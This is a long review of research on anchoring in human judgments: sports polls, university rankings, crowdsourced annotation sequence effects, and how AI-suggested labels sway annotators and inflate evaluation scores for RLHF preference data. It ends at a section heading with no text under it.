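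High correlations between successive polls therefore don't prove anchoring. Showing that preseason rank predicts final rank among teams with the same record doesn't prove it either, because voters watch the games and know about injuries and weak opponents, and whatever a researcher fails to measure can look like the lingering effect of the first ranking. Some researchers address this by estimating how far a well-informed voter should have moved each team. Others look for games whose results carry almost the same information, so that voters should react to them alike.

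### Judging voters by their own final ballots

In *Testing Bayesian Updating with the AP Top 25*, Stone (2008) analysed the ballots of 64 voters over the first seven weeks of the 2006 season. Nobody can observe a team's true rank, so Stone used each voter's final ballot in its place. By January a voter has seen every game, so the earlier ballots can be read as forecasts of the final ballot.

The benchmark combines two sets of frequencies. Stone first counted how often teams at each rank ended up in different parts of the final ballot. The team a voter ranked first before the season finished in that voter's top six 53% of the time. The team ranked tenth dropped off the final ballot 37.5% of the time. Scores from 1989 onwards then showed how often a home team from one part of the final ranking beat a team from another part by a given margin. Write r for a team's final rank and s for the score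 of this week's game. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

$$P(r \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(s)}$$

Sorting the teams by their expected final rank produces the ballot that the voter should have submitted.

These constructed ballots differed from the final ones by an average of 3.39 places per team, compared with 3.61 for the voters' actual ballots. Leaving last week's ballot unchanged would have produced a difference of 3.73, so voters made about a third of the improvement that the benchmark achieved with the same week's scores. The comparison somewhat overstates the benchmark's advantage, because Stone estimated the first set of frequencies from the same season. Stone and Zafar later estimated them from 2006 and 2007, applied them to 2008 and got similar, slightly weaker results.

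A general holdover bias would make voters move teams too little everywhere. Stone found a more complicated pattern:

| Previous rank and result | Average move | Estimated justified move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10, lost | Down 6.7 | Down 3.4 |
| 11–25, lost | Down 4.0 | Down 4.7 |
| 11–15, won | Up 1.3 | Up 0.3 |
| 21–25, won | Up 2.4 | Up 4.6 |

When a top-ten team lost, voters gave its earlier ranking too little weight and dropped it almost twice as far as the benchmark justified. Near the bottom of the ballot, they gave the earlier ranking too much weight, and winning teams rose only half as far as they should have.

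Stone explains this by how informative the ranks were. If unranked teams are counted as 35th, the teams in a voter's preseason top ten finished at 11.5 on average, and those ranked 11 to 25 finished at 25.6. Unranked teams that at least one other voter had ranked did only slightly worse, at 28.9. A top-ten rank therefore reflected a real difference that a single defeat should not erase, while rank 22 meant so little that one good win should have lifted a team past many others. Voters seem to have missed this distinction and reacted to whatever was most striking, such as a famous team's defeat.

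A single anchoring weight λ cannot describe this behaviour. If annotators resemble the voters, they will rely too heavily on an earlier ranking when it is least informative, which is when two outputs are nearly equal in quality. An anchor can also most easily reverse the preference between such outputs.

Final ballots have a serious weakness as a measure of truth, because voters might still be anchored when they fill them out. If voters rank a team three places too low in September because of its poor preseason rank, and still rank it three places too low in January, the September rank matches the benchmark and counts as correct. The method therefore can't detect anchoring that lasts all season, just as a check of fit to the Bradley-Terry model can miss uniformly anchored labels, which can fit the model perfectly.

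Stone recognised a related problem. Voters' updates are judged against their own final rankings, so the last few are correct almost by definition. The analysis stops after seven weeks for this reason, but that doesn't remove an anchor that lasts until January. Such an anchor would make early ranks better predictors of final ranks, so the moves treated as correct would be smaller than the games justified. Correcting for this would weaken the evidence that voters overreacted to top-ten defeats, but not the evidence that they moved low-ranked teams too little.

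### Their own ballots and everyone else's

Voters see two earlier rankings, their own and the combined one. Stone and Zafar separated the two using ballots from 2006 to 2008, with about 31,000 observations of a voter ranking a team. They extended the benchmark to include whether the combined ranking placed a team clearly higher or lower than the voter did. This reduced the benchmark's average distance from the final ballots from 3.5 places to 3.3, compared with 3.7 for the actual ballots. The combined ranking therefore contained information that individual voters lacked, so they had good reason to follow it to some extent.

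Voters followed the combined ranking too little. When a team won and the combined ranking placed it higher than the voter did, the voter should have moved it up about three places more than a winning team on which the two rankings agreed. Voters actually moved it up only about 1.5 places more. When a top-15 team won and the combined ranking placed it lower than the voter did, its rise should have been about two places smaller, but voters reduced it by less than one place.

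Stone and Zafar found no evidence that voters followed one another too closely, even though an information cascade seemed likely among sixty people who all see the same public ranking. They call the voters' behaviour "stubbornness". In the published version, *Do we follow others when we should outside the lab?* (Stone and Zafar, 2014), they reach the same conclusion but word it more cautiously, writing that voters appear to undervalue their peers' rankings.

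Voters underused most kinds of new information, not just the views of other people, and stayed too close to their own last ballots. After a win, they made about half of the justified adjustment for a better combined ranking, but only about a third of the adjustment for the margin of victory and almost none for playing at home. After a loss, their use of the combined ranking was closer to the benchmark, perhaps because a defeat is harder to explain away.

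Stone and Zafar also looked for signs that voters cared about their reputations. Newcomers to the poll followed the combined ranking more closely than voters with a few years' experience did. Voters as a whole followed it more closely in 2007 and 2008, when websites had begun to criticise individual ballots, than in 2006. Both patterns suggest that fear of criticism pushes people towards the consensus, but in this poll the effect was too weak to overcome voters' attachment to their own ballots.

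The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators scored each output before comparing the two, so the earlier ranking they knew was their own. If they behave like football voters, that ranking influences them more than their colleagues' labels do, and hiding those labels would not remove it. However, Stone and Zafar warn that the voters they studied are experts, and that less experienced people might be too easily persuaded by others.

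### Beating the bookmakers by a point

Andrews, Logan and Sinkey (2012), in *Identifying Confirmatory Bias in the Field*, object to building a benchmark this way. They argue that a researcher can never reconstruct everything a voter knows, so a gap between the real ballot and the constructed one may only mean that the constructed ballot is poor.

Their alternative uses the betting line, which is the margin by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. If the line is seven points, a team that wins by eight beats it and a team that wins by six misses it. Both results are close to what was expected, so voters should treat the two teams almost identically. Any sudden jump in poll points at the line would be unjustified, and researchers can detect it without modelling what voters ought to believe. This is a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold.

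Andrews and colleagues collected the games of 31 prominent teams from 1985 to 2008 and found 417 cases in which a ranked team finished within three and a half points of the betting line. Teams that just beat the line gained 29.7 more poll points than teams that just missed it, with a standard error of 11.3. With 60 voters, this is equivalent to half of them moving the team up one place. The effect was about the same early and late in the season, so voters did not learn to avoid it.

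The estimate of 29.7 is probably too high. Teams just above the line had won 88% of their games and teams just below it 84%. The difference is not statistically significant, but winning affects poll points a great deal. If losing teams get 300 fewer points than winning teams, a gap of four percentage points in the win rate adds 12 points to the estimate by itself. When Andrews and colleagues accounted for winning and for results against the line in earlier weeks, the effect was between 15 and 21 points, depending on how close to the line a game had to be to be included. Some of their more flexible curves gave effects above 200 points, which they attribute to fitting too complicated a curve to too few games.

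They interpret the jump as confirmation bias, in which voters who already think well of a ranked team treat weak good news about it as strong. The jump shows that voters reacted to a line with almost no meaning, but it is weaker evidence that their earlier opinion of the team was the cause. Every team in the comparison was ranked, and the same jump would appear if voters simply rewarded any team for beating the line, whatever they thought of it before. Separating the two explanations would require comparing teams that played similar games but that voters had rated very differently beforehand.

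Their criticism of constructed benchmarks is fair, but Stone's check against the final ballots partly addresses it. A badly constructed ballot would not predict the voters' own final opinions better than their real ballots did. The claim of overreaction is strongest for top-five teams that had just lost. In Stone and Zafar's figures for those teams, the benchmark was on average 3.9 places away from the final ballots, while the voters' real ballots were 4.9 places away.

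The betting-line comparison is more convincing than Stone's method for the games it covers, but those are only about 5% of the sample, and it cannot show how much weight voters generally give to last week's ranking. Stone's method does estimate that weight, but it assumes that the final ballots are reliable.

### From August to January

Lebovic and Sigelman (2001), in *The forecasting accuracy and determinants of football rankings*, studied weekly movements in the AP ranking from 1985 to 1995. Teams climbed slowly after wins and fell much faster after losses. A team was more likely to move up after a win if it had few earlier defeats, had beaten a ranked opponent, or had an opening above it. Lebovic and Sigelman conclude that voters process evidence like very conservative amateur statisticians.

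Teams fall further after losses than they rise after wins, but this is weak evidence of conservatism. Good teams usually win, so voters learn little from a win. One team can also only rise if another falls, so total rises and falls must roughly balance whether or not voters are biased. In Stone's data, wins outnumbered losses four to one, and the average fall of 4.8 places was about four times the average rise of 1.2. The effect of openings has a similar cause, since a team can move from ninth to eighth because a team above it lost, even if no voter has changed their mind about it.

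Much of the preseason ranking is gone by the end of the season. In 2024, 13 teams in the final AP Top 25 had started unranked, according to The New York Times' *No, preseason college football polls don't impact the Playoff like you might think*. The newsletter Confusion Matrix reports that in the following season, six of the preseason top 15 finished outside the ranking and Indiana won the championship after starting 20th.

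Twelve of the 25 teams in the 2024 preseason ranking were still ranked at the end of the season, whereas a random draw of 25 from the roughly 130 eligible teams would have included about five of them. That is too much turnover for a ranking that merely reproduces itself, but holdover bias is still possible, because the seven extra teams could reflect good forecasting, anchoring or both.

*And After That, Who Knows?* (2011) compares the media and coaches' polls with a computer rating. It reports that both polls were significantly accurate near the top of the ranking but not near the bottom, while the computer rating was accurate in both places. Part of the polls' decline in accuracy is due to teams being closer in quality lower down, and the rest is due to voters' errors. This agrees with Stone's finding that voters update poorly near the bottom, and the comparison doesn't depend on treating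 anyone's final ballot as the truth.

Last year's success can distort this year's first ranking as well. Hawkins, Lindner and colleagues (2015), in *Overrating Bruins, Underrating Badgers*, compared preseason and end-of-season ranks in AP's college basketball poll for 115 teams over 25 seasons. Teams that had done well in the previous year's championship tournament tended to start too high and then fall. If voters had weighted last year's result properly, it should not have predicted their errors. Some of the pattern may be mechanical, though, because successful teams start near the top, where they have more room to fall than to rise. The falls show that a season of new results corrected at least part of the mistake.

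### The first world university rankings

Football voters always have an earlier ranking to look back on, because even the preseason ballot follows last year's final poll. University rankings come closer to allowing a before-and-after comparison. In 2004 the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a British weekly, published its first ranking of the world's universities. Forty per cent of a university's score came from a survey in which academics listed up to 30 leading universities in their own broad area, such as science or medicine. The rest came from citations, the ratio of staff to students, employers' opinions, and the shares of international staff and students.

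*Anchoring effects in world university rankings* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2010) tests whether the ranking influenced the reputation survey that fed into it. The ranking was first published after the 2004 survey, so only academics who answered in 2005 and 2006 could have seen it beforehand. The sample was the 197 universities that appeared in the top 200 more than once in the ranking's first three years.

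They first had to work out what academics had answered in each year, because the published survey scores combined answers from several years. A university with a published score of 70 in 2004 and 75 in 2005 must have scored 80 in the new 2005 answers, if equal numbers of academics responded each year. Bowman and Bastedo then fitted a set of linked regressions. These estimate how well the overall ranking in one year predicts the survey score in a later year among universities with the same earlier survey score. Both quantities are in standard deviations:

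| Earlier year | Later survey | Effect of the earlier ranking | Effect of the earlier survey score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 2005 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 2004 | 2006 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2005 | 2006 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

Take two universities that academics had rated equally in 2004, one of which the overall ranking placed a standard deviation higher. In the 2005 survey it scored 0.35 standard deviations higher. The second year's ranking had no such effect on the third survey. Earlier survey scores did not raise later rankings either, which suggests that the influence ran from the ranking to the survey. (The relationship was even negative in the last pair of years, but Bowman and Bastedo trace this to including two closely related survey scores in one model.)

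They conclude that the first ranking anchored academics' opinions and that the second had little further effect. Survey scores also became more stable from year to year, as one would expect if opinions had settled around a published ranking.

Measurement error could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the survey and the ranking's other ingredients both measure the same underlying reputation, with errors as large as the real differences between universities. The best prediction of the next survey then gives the survey and the other ingredients a weight of one third each, even if no academic has ever looked at the ranking. If the survey's error variance fell to a tenth of its original size, the weight on the other ingredients would drop to 0.08. An unusually noisy first survey could therefore explain why only the first ranking seemed to matter, and also why the scores became more stable. But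 it would have to have been much noisier than the later ones, and Bowman and Bastedo think the number of respondents grew only slightly, so this explanation looks possible but less likely than theirs.

Another explanation is ordinary learning. Few academics know much about universities on other continents, so they can learn from a ranking that includes citation counts. A person who then lists a university they had overlooked may be acting sensibly. The second ranking largely repeated the first and added little new information, so learning explains its lack of effect as well as anchoring does. However, the academics named leaders in their own area, and an overall ranking gives little information about any one area. This favours anchoring by making pure learning less plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.35 was excessive.

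The 2004 survey was not entirely free of earlier rankings either, because Shanghai Jiao Tong University had published a world ranking in 2003. American universities held 13 of the top 15 places in that ranking and nine in the first *Times* ranking. They then lost ground in the later surveys, by 0.15 standard deviations in 2005 compared with other universities of equal standing. Bowman and Bastedo suggest that some academics may have followed the Shanghai list in 2004 and the *Times* list afterwards. If so, the 2004 survey was already anchored to the Shanghai list, which complicates the before-and-after comparison but fits the idea that published rankings shape opinion.

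Older American evidence supports the same conclusion. Bowman and Bastedo cite their own earlier finding that the magazine *U.S. News* influenced universities' reputations mainly in the early years of its ranking. They also cite Stake's 2006 study of law schools, which found that a school's rank predicted changes in its academic reputation the following year, and that rank and reputation became more alike over time. None of these studies recorded which respondents had read the rankings.

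In a shorter article, *"Anchoring" the World University Rankings*, Bowman and Bastedo (2011) recommend asking academics to rate only programmes in their own discipline. People who know the work first-hand have less need of a published list.

### From polls to preference labels

Football voters and preference annotators both judge quality that nobody has fully defined, sometimes with an earlier ranking in view. The biggest difference is that football teams keep playing. A team that voters have placed too high will probably lose soon, and voters can correct the mistake on the next ballot, but most annotators judge an output only once. Preference labelling also has no January ballot, so it has no direct equivalent of Stone's benchmark.

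AP chooses which journalists vote, and their ballots are public, so a voter can be ridiculed for an odd ballot or may earn respect for an independent one. Annotators are anonymous to everyone except their employer. If their pay depends on speed or agreement, they have more reason to conform than the football voters, and they might not show the stubbornness Stone and Zafar found. Some football voters also have private interests that annotators lack. In *Conflicts of Interest Distort Public Evaluations*, Kotchen and Potoski (2011) found that coaches, who vote in a separate poll, distort their ballots.

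Knowledge of the subject probably matters too. An annotator comparing two proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics is more like an academic naming foreign universities than a journalist who watches football every Saturday. The university results may be a better guide to such cases, though the statistical evidence for them is weaker.

All of these researchers had to infer what people would have thought without the earlier ranking, because everyone could see it. An annotation team can observe this directly by showing the ranking to only a random half of its annotators.

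## Records of annotation work: does one judgment pull the next?

Few annotation teams have run that experiment, but many keep a log of who labelled which item and in what order. If an annotator's previous label influences the next one, neighbouring labels in the log should be correlated. The previous label belongs to a different item, so it provides almost no information about the quality of the current item. It is probably a weaker anchor than a ranking of the same outputs, but nearly any influence it has is unjustified.

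### Regressing each label on the one before

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this with a simple regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

Here Y is the label that annotator i gives item t, G is an expert's label for the same item, and η is random error. The coefficient β₁ measures how much the label depends on the annotator's previous label when the true answer is held fixed. It is zero for an annotator who judges every item on its merits, and anchoring would make it positive. A negative value could come from contrast, where a good item makes the next one look worse, or from the gambler's fallacy, where an annotator who has just answered "true" feels that a "false" is due.

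They applied the regression to four existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled:

| Task | β₁ among reliable workers |
| --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (true or false) | −0.17 |
| Which of two events happened first? (two options) | −0.57 |
| How much of each emotion does a headline express? (0–100) | −0.01, not significant |
| How well does a machine translation keep the meaning? (0–100) | 0.03 |

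The coefficients for the two-option tasks are changes in log-odds. After giving one answer, a worker's odds of giving it again were about 16% lower in the sentence task and 43% lower in the event task, which is the opposite of anchoring. The headline task may show no effect because workers rated six other qualities between one rating of anger and the next.

The translation task is most like scoring AI outputs, and it is the only one where labels moved towards the previous label. The effect was small for reliable workers and much larger (0.19) for those who failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, it shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle into a scale.

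The figure of 0.03 may be too low. The translation data had no expert scores, so the researchers used the average score of the reliable workers as the true answer. Everyone working on a batch saw its sentences in the same order, so that average includes any pull they shared. In a cruder comparison, sentences that followed a high-scoring sentence received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one, whereas a coefficient of 0.03 would produce a gap of only about 0.07. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of fifteen workers, a gap of 0.12 remained. Giving each worker a different random order would have turned this shared error into noise that averaging reduces.

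Nobody seems to have published this regression for preference comparisons of AI outputs. One obstacle is missing data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify annotators, and they rarely record what else an annotator saw that day. The regression also suits pairwise choices poorly because the previous label is only "left" or "right", so β₁ would measure little besides a habit of repeating or switching sides. The regression would work better on the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores that some teams collect before the comparison.

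More recently, researchers have reported order effects in other labelling tasks. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites two studies from 2024, one on the sentiment of product reviews and one on hate speech and offensive language. It also describes another contrast effect, though only as an anecdote from one annotator, who felt more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

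### Search results and film ratings

Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, compared groups of assessors instead of using a regression. They chose a target document for each of 400 queries from the Bing search engine. One group of professional assessors rated only the target, as Bad, Good or Perfect. Two other groups rated a different document for the same query before rating the target. Three assessors in each group judged every document, and the study used the majority label.

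Assessors who had just rated a document Good or Perfect were more likely to give the target that same label than assessors who saw the target alone. After a Bad (irrelevant) document, they were less likely to label the target Bad.

The evidence for a shift was very strong after Good documents (a chi-squared value of 80) and much weaker for the other two shifts. The published p-values for those two, 0.003 and 0.009, match a test with one degree of freedom. Comparing three labels between two groups takes two, which raises the p-values to about 0.01 and 0.03.

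Lenient assessors may also explain part of the apparent pull. The same person rated both documents, so a lenient assessor would tend to rate both Good even if the first had no influence on the second. Shokouhi and colleagues grouped the targets by the first document's label, which would concentrate lenient assessors' ratings in the Good and Perfect groups.

They also had to reconcile their result with earlier work by Scholer and colleagues, who found that assessors who saw many highly relevant documents at the start gave lower labels later on. They propose that a single document makes people expect another like it, while a long run of highly relevant ones raises their standards. If that is right, the direction of a sequence effect depends on how far back in the sequence one looks.

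Online ratings provide far more data but much less control. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (Yang, Zhang and Zhou, 2012) analysed a million ratings by 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. After rating a film whose average was below two stars, users gave the next film 2.72 stars on average, compared with 4.16 after a film whose average was above 4.5.

Nearly all of this 1.44-star difference arises because users tended to rate good films next to other good films. Compared with other people's ratings of the same films, the ratings were 0.05 stars lower after a bad film and 0.03 stars higher after a good one, which leaves a gap of less than a tenth of a star.

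Yang and colleagues then examined each user's whole rating history. More than 70% of users had a positive correlation between neighbouring ratings, compared with fewer than 50% after the researchers shuffled the order. They attribute this to anchoring, but users chose what to rate and when. Someone who loves westerns and rates five in a row will rate them all above the films' averages without any anchor. The correlation also faded slowly as the distance between two ratings grew, which fits lasting tastes or moods at least as well as the influence of the previous rating.

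### Does the second response have an advantage?

Preference datasets record where each output appeared. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, and the remaining tasks averaged to no preference. The difference of 5.1 percentage points is too large to be chance in a dataset of roughly 9,100 pairs. Much of it comes from close calls. Annotators rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 "slightly better" in 14.8%.

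Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last. The separate helpfulness scores also favour Response 2, which scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, while Response 1 scored higher in 33.9%, as expected if the second responses really were better. However, reading order could have affected the scores too, and annotators who scored first could then have let those scores influence their comparisons.

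Other datasets suggest that people have little or no position bias on average. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) covers 27,734 comparisons with the responses in random order. People preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, though three language-model judges all favoured it. *Cheems* reports no significant position preference among its human annotators. These results make uneven assignment the more likely explanation for HelpSteer2-Preference, although a different interface or workforce could still produce a real bias. Individual annotators could also have opposite biases that average out to 50%.

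*PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, shows how uneven placement of correct answers can look like position bias. The correct answer appeared second in most of the items its human annotators saw, so an annotator who ignored position and answered well would still have chosen the second option more often.

### Judging the same pair twice

Asking people to repeat a judgment shows how much their labels vary when they can't see an earlier ranking. In the memory study's three-day retest, participants preferred the same response 68% of the time. A person who picks their favourite with 80% probability each time would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

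With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. Some changes may not have been reversals, because the scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included "about the same". Some participants may also have remembered their first choice, which would have raised the agreement.

The 68% agreement is most useful as a baseline. If a team repeated the exercise with the earlier choices on the screen and agreement rose to 84%, that would be halfway from 68% to perfect agreement, or an anchoring weight λ of 0.5 on the linear reading. Without the baseline, 84% would look like good reliability.

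Annotators repeated their own labels somewhat more often on hidden repeats in a different task. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled examples with categories that included "annoying". One kept the same label in 61 of 80 repeats (76%) and the other in 67 of 80 (84%). The second annotator also called 10.0% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 5.6% in another. The batches came from different days, and the rate was flat within each batch.

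Some annotation procedures are designed to make judgments consistent. Cheems annotators score each response, rank the responses, and then resolve any contradictions between the two, so it's impossible to tell from the final labels how often a fresh judgment would have differed. A recorded choice may also be a poor guide to what an annotator would later defend, since annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences.

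### Removing the inconsistent annotators

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues examined what would change if people who give unstable labels were dropped. They began with PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases where someone had given an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator had scored the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference.

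For the filtering, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Few of these prompts were near-duplicates, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as in a random set.

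The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated majority votes by panels of five, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. They report that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed count, the label changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. These changes alone don't show which labels are right.

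The measure itself could produce part of the gap, because it can make raters look reliable simply for being strict. Someone who considers every prompt about self-harm extremely harmful will rate them all near 100, where there is little room to vary, and will count as consistent, while a rater who distinguishes carefully between those prompts will have a larger spread and may count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

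Filtering out inconsistent annotators would also be a poor defence against anchoring. An annotator who remembers an earlier score and repeats it is perfectly consistent, so the filter would keep the most anchored people and remove some who had looked again and changed their minds. Hidden repeats are more informative if the annotator has had time to forget the first score. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between.

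### Several causes, one correlation

Even a complete log would leave the cause of a sequence effect uncertain. Suppose an annotator's mood changes slowly and accounts for 3% of the variance in their scores. The annotator then gives neighbouring scores in nearly the same mood, and if the items are in random order, the regression gives a β₁ of about 0.03. That is as large as the coefficient for reliable workers in the translation task, even without anchoring. Fatigue that gradually makes someone harsher would also produce a positive β₁.

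Fatigue alone probably doesn't explain the translation result, because it should strengthen the correlation towards the end of a batch, and the correlation weakened. This decline would appear if workers were still adjusting their standards early in a batch, or if they relied on the previous score until they gained experience.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that many annotators could share such drift, because long exposure to distressing material under similar working conditions could make them favour emotionally validating answers. If this raised the preference for such answers by 15 percentage points in 20% of the labels, the overall preference would rise by 3 points, however many people took part. The hypothesis is untested, and the paper's evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference annotation. If the hypothesis is correct,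 annotators' labels would drift together over time, much as they would if everyone had seen the same earlier ranking.

Opposite effects can also cancel, because β₁ measures only the net effect of the previous score. An annotator might be pulled towards that score on some items and pushed away from it on others. A coefficient near zero, as in the headline task, could therefore reflect two sizeable opposing effects or none.

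## Experiments that show annotators a label before or after they judge

Researchers can't use an annotation project's log to separate anchoring from moods, fatigue or lenient standards. They can do better with an experiment because they decide who sees an earlier label and can compare those people with others who never saw it. Most such experiments show people a machine's label, and most use tasks other than choosing between two outputs.

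### Correcting a machine's draft

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice of correcting machine labels to the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English sentences. In 1993 its builders compared annotators who labelled each word's part of speech from scratch with annotators who corrected an automatic tagger. The correctors were much faster and agreed with each other more often (96.5% against 92.8%). The builders also judged the corrected labels better, and projects in many other languages adopted the method.

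Higher agreement could mean that correction works well, or that both annotators left the same machine errors in place. To find out, Berzak and colleagues took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and randomly assigned roles to five trained students for each sentence. One student analysed the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed that analysis. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. The fifth student ranked the finished versions wherever they differed, also without knowing the sources.

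In these disagreements, the fifth student preferred the version that a person had started 57% to 64% of the time. This rose to between 74% and 85% where a reviewer had approved something that only one of the parsers had proposed, and fell to between 52% and 58% where both parsers had made the same choice. Most of the damage therefore came from reviewers approving mistakes peculiar to one parser.

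Anchoring may not explain the whole quality gap. Two people worked on each human version and only one on each parser version, so there was an extra chance to correct mistakes in the human versions. The human versions also involved an earlier label, since the second student saw the first one's analysis, and that student left about 95% of the words unchanged.

### Suggested labels for a subjective task

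Comparing two chatbot answers leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than grammatical analysis, which has a rulebook. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task with similar room for disagreement. Their 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations, mostly of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and help during the pandemic. Annotators ticked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them ticked it.

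A control group worked without help. Three other groups also saw the themes that the language model GPT-4 had picked for each excerpt. One saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. The third group found the suggested options already highlighted on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggestions that annotators also chose:

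| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Control group | Groups that saw the suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Uptake stayed far above the control group's level even when annotators were told that the suggestions came from AI. Highlighting the options produced the most unanimous choices. Another group saw suggestions from a second language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and adopted 65% of them by majority.

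Majority figures exaggerate how far individual annotators moved. Suppose every suggestion was equally convincing, and seeing it raised each annotator's chance of ticking that theme from 45% to 70%. The share of suggested themes ticked by a majority would then rise from 41% to 84%, about as much as in the experiment. On the linear reading, the individual shift gives an anchoring weight λ of 25/55, or 0.45, while the majority figures would give 0.73. Real suggestions vary in how convincing they are, so 0.45 is only a rough guide, and it includes any influence that was justified.

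The shift could lead a public health team to quite different conclusions about the speakers. The control group labeled only 4 of the 200 excerpts as mentioning basing health decisions on data, by far the fewest for any of three personal motives. Annotators who saw the suggestions as plain text gave 19 excerpts that label, as many as they labeled with the wish to get back to normal life.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. The control group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, and the groups that saw suggestions averaged between 66 and 79. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time. In a second set of conversations, from Boston, annotators averaged 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them.

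Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than the control group, with small to medium differences. But they did no better on the comprehension questions hidden among the excerpts, which annotators failed 11.6% of the time overall. These questions came from cases on which nearly everyone had agreed in a pilot, so they could detect gross inattention but probably not a subtle change in understanding.

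Schroeder and colleagues interpret the uptake of suggestions as anchoring, but some of it may have been sensible. An annotator can easily overlook one of 20 themes, and a suggestion then works as a reminder. The study has no expert labels to show which group was right. Someone comparing two responses has only two options to consider, so a displayed ranking could well have a smaller effect on preference labels.

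### Circular evaluation

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the annotators' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because people who had seen the suggestions chose labels closer to them.

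An example shows why this is a problem. Suppose reward models X and Y each agree with the choices people make without seeing a model's choice on 60 of 100 preference pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. Annotators then label the same pairs with X's choice on the screen, and they go along with X in half of the 40 cases where they would have disagreed with it.

| Labels used as the standard | Agreement with X | Agreement with Y |
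| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh choices | 60 | 60 |
| Choices made with X's choice in view | 80 | 56 |

X gains the 20 labels that changed. Y had agreed with 12 of those labels before the change and agrees with only 8 afterwards, so it loses four. A developer who relied on the second row would choose X by a wide margin, although the two models are equally good. In general, if a model truly agrees with people at rate a, showing its choices raises the measured rate to

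$$a' = a + \lambda(1-a)$$

Here λ is 0.5. Weak models can gain the most, since a model that already agrees with people 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points.

Berzak and colleagues measured this distortion with real systems. They scored both parsers against all three versions of the corpus, counting a word as correct only if its grammatical link and the type of link were both right:

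| Version used as the standard | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started by a person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Started by Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Started by RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored almost the same against the human version. Each parser beat the other on the version that began with its own output. Unlike Y in the example, the rival parser also scored higher on that version than on the human one, because the two parsers shared some errors that the reviewers had left in place.

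Language models probably share errors in the same way. GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (0.62) than either did with the unaided annotators. If people label data with one model's help, testing a second model on those labels could therefore still overstate its accuracy.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common workflow in which a language-model judge scores an output, a reviewer corrects the scores they disagree with, and the corrections go back to the judge as examples. The judge then learns from labels it helped to produce. If agreement between the judge and the reviewers rises over time, the judge may be improving, or the reviewers may be deferring to it more.

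### Useful advice or too much influence?

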